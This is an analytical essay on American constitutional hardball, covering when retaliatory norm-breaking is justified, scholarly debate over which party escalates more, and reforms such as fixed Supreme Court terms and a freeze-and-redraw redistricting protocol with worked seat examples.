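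In *Democracy-Reinforcing Hardball* (2025), the political scientist David Bateman argues that scholars who want to protect democracy often tell parties to avoid hardball, but also recommend reforms that may be impossible to pass without it. He offers a framework for working out when hardball might strengthen democracy, and calls for research on when it does. His argument is a good objection to a blanket ban on hardball, but it does not show that retaliation is always justified.

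The most persuasive American example of justified norm-breaking comes from the civil rights movement. Elinson (2024) uses historical evidence to argue that reformers in Congress had to break norms to pass the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Congress's customs had protected the people who already held power. Both parties had members on each side, so the reformers were not retaliating against the other party. Their conduct was justified, regardless of who had broken a norm first, because it extended democratic rights to people who had been denied them.

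The political theorist Jan-Werner Mueller (2020) thinks that answering rule-breaking with rule-breaking usually speeds up the erosion of democracy, but that on rare occasions nothing else will save it. In The Jordan Times (2020) version of his column, he says that when would-be autocrats use the letter of the law against the spirit of democratic institutions, "their opponents should do the opposite". This advice works only if people can agree on who is defending the spirit, and in 2016 both parties said they were.

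### Who is responding to whom?

Two parties can escalate without wanting to, even when each believes it is only matching the other. Suppose each party thinks its rival's acts do a quarter more harm than the rival thinks they do, and retaliates in full. A breach worth 4 seats brings a reply worth 5, which brings one worth 6.25, and the tenth reply is worth about 37.

Law professors have argued at length about which American party is mainly responding to the other. Fishkin and Pozen (2018), in *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball*, accept that both parties play hardball, but argue that Republicans have played it more often and more aggressively since the mid-1990s. They attribute the difference partly to donors, primary challenges and ideology. For example, a party that wants a smaller federal government has less reason to dislike a government shutdown. They also point out that Obama did not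 try to install Merrick Garland on the Supreme Court without the Senate's consent, as some commentators had urged.

David Bernstein replied that Fishkin and Pozen had overlooked Democratic hardball, especially Obama's nuclear agreement with Iran, and that it takes two sides to cause a government shutdown. He doubted that anyone could say which party plays harder when both play hardball. In *Evaluating Constitutional Hardball* (2019), Fishkin and Pozen answered that he was confusing reciprocity with symmetry, since one party can break norms more than the other even when each is responding to the other.

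They judge a shutdown by asking which side demanded a change to the existing budget. During the shutdown that began in December 2018, House Democrats repeatedly passed bills that would have reopened the government without new conditions. Donald Trump demanded $5.7 billion for a border wall, and had said beforehand that he would be "proud to shut down the government". By the same standard, Democrats were responsible for the shutdown of January 2018, when they held out for protection for DACA recipients and gave up within three days. The standard is useful, though it favours whichever party is happier with the current budget. It also shows that Bernstein was too pessimistic about assigning responsibility, at least for shutdowns.

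Fishkin and Pozen also compare three states in late 2018. Republican legislators in Michigan and Wisconsin passed bills to take powers away from newly elected Democratic governors. National Republican leaders hardly criticised the bills, although Michigan's outgoing Republican governor vetoed some of the most contentious ones. New Jersey Democrats proposed a redistricting plan that many people considered a gerrymander, but dropped it after prominent Democrats attacked it. *Electoral Dynamics of Constitutional Hardball* found in experiments that party leaders can reduce their supporters' enthusiasm for hardball by criticising it.

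In *Hardball vs. Beanball*, Shugerman (2019) argues that Fishkin and Pozen understate the difference between the parties. In baseball, a pitcher plays hardball by throwing close to the batter to intimidate him, while a beanball is a pitch aimed at his head. Shugerman uses "beanball" for fundamentally anti-democratic tactics, especially those that keep opponents from voting, and argues that Republicans have used them more. Fishkin and Pozen doubt that there is a sharp line between the two, but agree that some hardball does much more damage than the rest. In their example, a Senate majority does less damage by ending the custom that lets senators block judges from their home states than officials do by removing eligible voters from the rolls with a sloppy method that mostly hurts the other party.

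These scholars have no agreed way to add up acts as different as a shutdown, a voter purge and a treaty-like agreement. Bernstein had written a book about the Obama administration's lawlessness, and Shugerman says he isn't a neutral umpire. Fishkin and Pozen acknowledge that a longer history might show cycles in which the party that lost out in one period plays hardest in the next. They also predicted that Democrats would not keep pace with Republicans, which held up poorly in the redistricting fight. Republicans moved first, but California matched the number of seats Texas had targeted.

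Even if Republicans have broken more norms overall, a particular Democratic breach is not necessarily a fair response, because a party can always find some grievance from the past thirty years to cite as justification.

### Telling a conditional principle from an excuse

A narrower test looks at the response itself. A party that claims to be acting on a conditional principle is more believable if:

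- it announced beforehand what it would do and what would trigger it;
- its response is proportionate to the breach;
- the response ends when the other side stops;
- it would accept the same response from the other side in the same position.

The table applies the test to Lindsey Graham's support for confirming Amy Coney Barrett and to California's new congressional map.

| | Graham, 2020 | California, 2025 |
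|---|---|---|
| **Announced beforehand** | No. He had promised to wait for the election | Yes. Newsom made his threat before Texas acted |
| **Proportionate** | Unclear. His grievance was about how Democrats had treated nominees | Yes. Both maps targeted five seats |
| **Ends when the other side stops** | No. Justices serve for life, and he offered no rule for the future | Partly. The map is temporary, but its end date does not depend on Texas |
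| **Acceptable from the other side** | Unclear. He predicted that Democrats would do the same, not that they would be right to | Unclear. Democrats would have to accept a Republican map that answered one of theirs |

California does much better, but it has not yet had to meet the last condition, which is the hardest to fake. An opportunist can announce a threat, match the other side's seats and include an end date without giving up anything he wants. He has to give something up only when his rival has the better claim to retaliate.

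An honest party can also fail the first condition because it didn't anticipate the breach. Before 2016, no Democrat had announced how the party would respond if the Senate refused to consider a Supreme Court nominee. A party in that position can announce now what it will do if the breach happens again.

A party should reply with somewhat less than the harm it thinks it has suffered, because it is judging its own injury and may overestimate it. If each party in the escalating feud above replied with three-fifths of the harm it thought it had suffered, a breach worth 4 seats would bring a reply worth 3, then one worth 2.25, and the feud would die away. This would sometimes leave a real injury partly unanswered, and a determined opportunist might find that worth exploiting.

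The third condition counts against permanent retaliation. A legislature can replace a district map, but if Democrats added justices to the Supreme Court, those justices would remain after Republicans changed their behavior. Republicans could restore the balance only by adding more.

### Rules that need little good faith

Parties would have less to argue about if the rules gave them fewer chances to cheat. *Hardball and/as Anti-Hardball* (Pozen, 2019) uses "anti-hardball" for reforms that make hardball by either side less likely. Pozen suggests looking for rules that both parties would choose if neither knew which of them would hold power (a "veil of ignorance").

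Real politicians know who holds power now, but a delayed start date can give them some of the same uncertainty. Suppose a rule against tilting elections costs the party in office 1 and saves the other party 2. The majority thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of holding office next term, but only an even chance in ten years. For a single term, the rule is worth:

If it applies next term: 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4

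If it applies in ten years: 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The majority would accept the rule if it began in ten years, but not if it began immediately. Delay could help pass limits on presidential power, which parties tend to lose interest in once they win the White House. Glassman, who supports several such limits, doubts that Democrats would pass them if they controlled the presidency and Congress in 2029, since they mostly passed up the chance in 2009 and 2021. They might find it easier to limit a president who would take office years later. But whoever holds power shortly before the start date could repeal the rule, so delay works best when repeal is difficult, as with a constitutional amendment.

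Posner and Sunstein object that a veil can hide information people need. Someone deciding in 1990 whether senators should be able to filibuster judges could have been impartial without foreseeing how hostile the parties would become. It may also matter who is likely to use a power, not only how often each party will have it. A scheduled review would help with the first problem, but would also give the party in office a chance to rewrite the rule in its favour.

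#### Commissions and fixed terms for justices

Independent commissions take redistricting away from the politicians who gain from it, and Pozen notes that most of the world uses them. A party that controls a legislature has little reason to set up a commission, but voters can sometimes create one themselves. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that Arizona's voters could give a commission the power to draw congressional districts. When Pozen wrote, 18 states allowed voters to amend the state constitution without involving legislators.

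But a commission binds only its own state. A party that accepts one where it is strong gives up House seats while its rival keeps gerrymandering elsewhere. By 2025, California's voters were no longer willing to accept that. A national requirement would solve the problem, but members of Congress who owe their seats to gerrymanders would have to vote for it.

For the Supreme Court, Pozen favours appointing a justice every two years and moving justices to a different role after 18 years. Each presidential term would bring two appointments, and neither a death nor a well-timed retirement would give a president an extra one. The schedule alone would not have saved Merrick Garland's nomination, because a hostile Senate could still refuse to vote. The reform would also need a rule for such refusals.

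Republicans have little reason to give up a conservative majority on the Court, as Pozen recognises. He thinks they might agree if they feared that Democrats would otherwise add justices. Suppose Republicans value the present Court at 10, a Court with fixed terms at 6 and a Court that Democrats have packed at 0. If t is the chance of packing, they should accept fixed terms when:

10 × (1 − t) < 6, which means t > 0.4

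A party may therefore have to use hardball, or believably threaten it, to reach a rule that prevents it. But as Pozen points out, a party makes its threat less believable by openly describing it as a bargaining tactic. Democrats would also have to prefer fixed terms for justices to a Court they had packed, or they would have no reason to settle once they had the votes to pack it.

Some of Pozen's other proposals would be harder for Republicans to see as neutral. He counts automatic voter registration and more early voting as anti-hardball because they leave less room for fights over access to the polls, but he concedes that they would probably help Democrats for a while. That advantage does not make the reforms unfair, but Democrats who promote them as neutral rules should expect some suspicion.

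#### Letting rivals draw the map together

A commission needs members whom both parties trust. Some earlier proposals had an independent authority split a state in two and let each party draw the districts in one part. According to *The Fairness of Redistricting Ghost* (2024), each party then does about as well as the average of its best and worst possible maps, if the authority chooses the split fairly. In *A Partisan Districting Protocol with Provably Nonpartisan Outcomes* (2017), Pegden, Procaccia and Yu designed a procedure that needs no neutral person.

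One party divides the state into districts. The other freezes one of them, making it final, and redraws the rest. The first party then freezes one of the new districts and redraws what remains, and so on until every district is final. Neither party can freeze a district it drew itself, so packing an opponent's voters together is less useful than usual.

Suppose a state has 300 voters and three districts of 100. Democrats have 120 voters and Republicans have 180. If Democrats drew the map alone, they could win two seats by putting 60 of their voters in each of two districts. If Republicans drew it alone, they could win all three by putting 60 of their voters in each. The table shows what happens under the procedure when both parties play as well as they can.

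| | Democrats draw first | Republicans draw first |
|---|---|---|
| **First map** | Two districts with 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans, and one with 100 Republicans | Three districts with 40 Democrats and 60 Republicans |
| **First freeze** | Republicans freeze the all-Republican district | Democrats freeze any one of the three |
| **Voters left** | 120 Democrats, 80 Republicans | 80 Democrats, 120 Republicans |
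| **Second map** | Republicans draw one district with 80 Republicans and 20 Democrats, and one with 100 Democrats | Democrats draw one district with 80 Democrats and 20 Republicans, and one with 100 Republicans |
| **Second freeze** | Democrats freeze the all-Democratic district | Republicans freeze the all-Republican district |
| **Seats** | Democrats 1, Republicans 2 | Democrats 1, Republicans 2 |

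Democrats win one seat whoever goes first. In the left-hand column, Republicans would gain nothing by freezing a different district first. If they froze a district with 60 Democrats, they would lose that seat and still win the other two.

In a state with very many districts, a party with a share *a* of the voters, up to half, wins a share 2*a*² of the seats. With 40 per cent of the voters it would win 32 per cent of the seats, compared with 80 per cent if it drew the map alone and none if its rival did. A party with most of the voters can't end up with a minority of the seats, though the result is not proportional. In Pennsylvania in 2012, Democrats got 51 per cent of the vote but Republicans won 13 of the 18 seats. In the model, Democrats would have won nine or ten, depending on who drew first.

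The procedure also makes it harder to pack a particular group of voters into one district. If the group is the size of one district, either party can keep any district from containing more than 2/√*n* of the group, where *n* is the number of districts. In a state with 36 districts, that limit is a third.

These seat totals ignore geography, but real districts have to be connected and often compact. A party with a majority in every neighbourhood would win every seat under any map. The model also treats a district with 50.1 per cent support as a certain win, which no real party would do.

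*Agentmandering* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tried a version with real census and voting data, with AI language models playing the two parties. The models chose among computer-generated maps instead of drawing their own. The paper reports less partisan bias and much more consistent results than other computer methods gave, but its measures show little about who wins seats. It calculates bias from the average Democratic vote share across districts. In the three-district example, that average is 40 per cent on every possible map, whether Democrats win two seats or none.

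A party that already controls redistricting would usually lose by adopting the procedure. In the example, Republicans get three seats if they draw the next map alone, one if Democrats do, and two under the procedure. Each party should therefore refuse the procedure if it thinks it has more than an even chance of drawing the map. Both would accept only if neither thought it was the favourite to draw the map, or if both disliked the risk of a very bad one. The procedure is most likely to be adopted in states where the parties share control of the government, since neither can pass its own map there and a judge may draw it if they don't agree.
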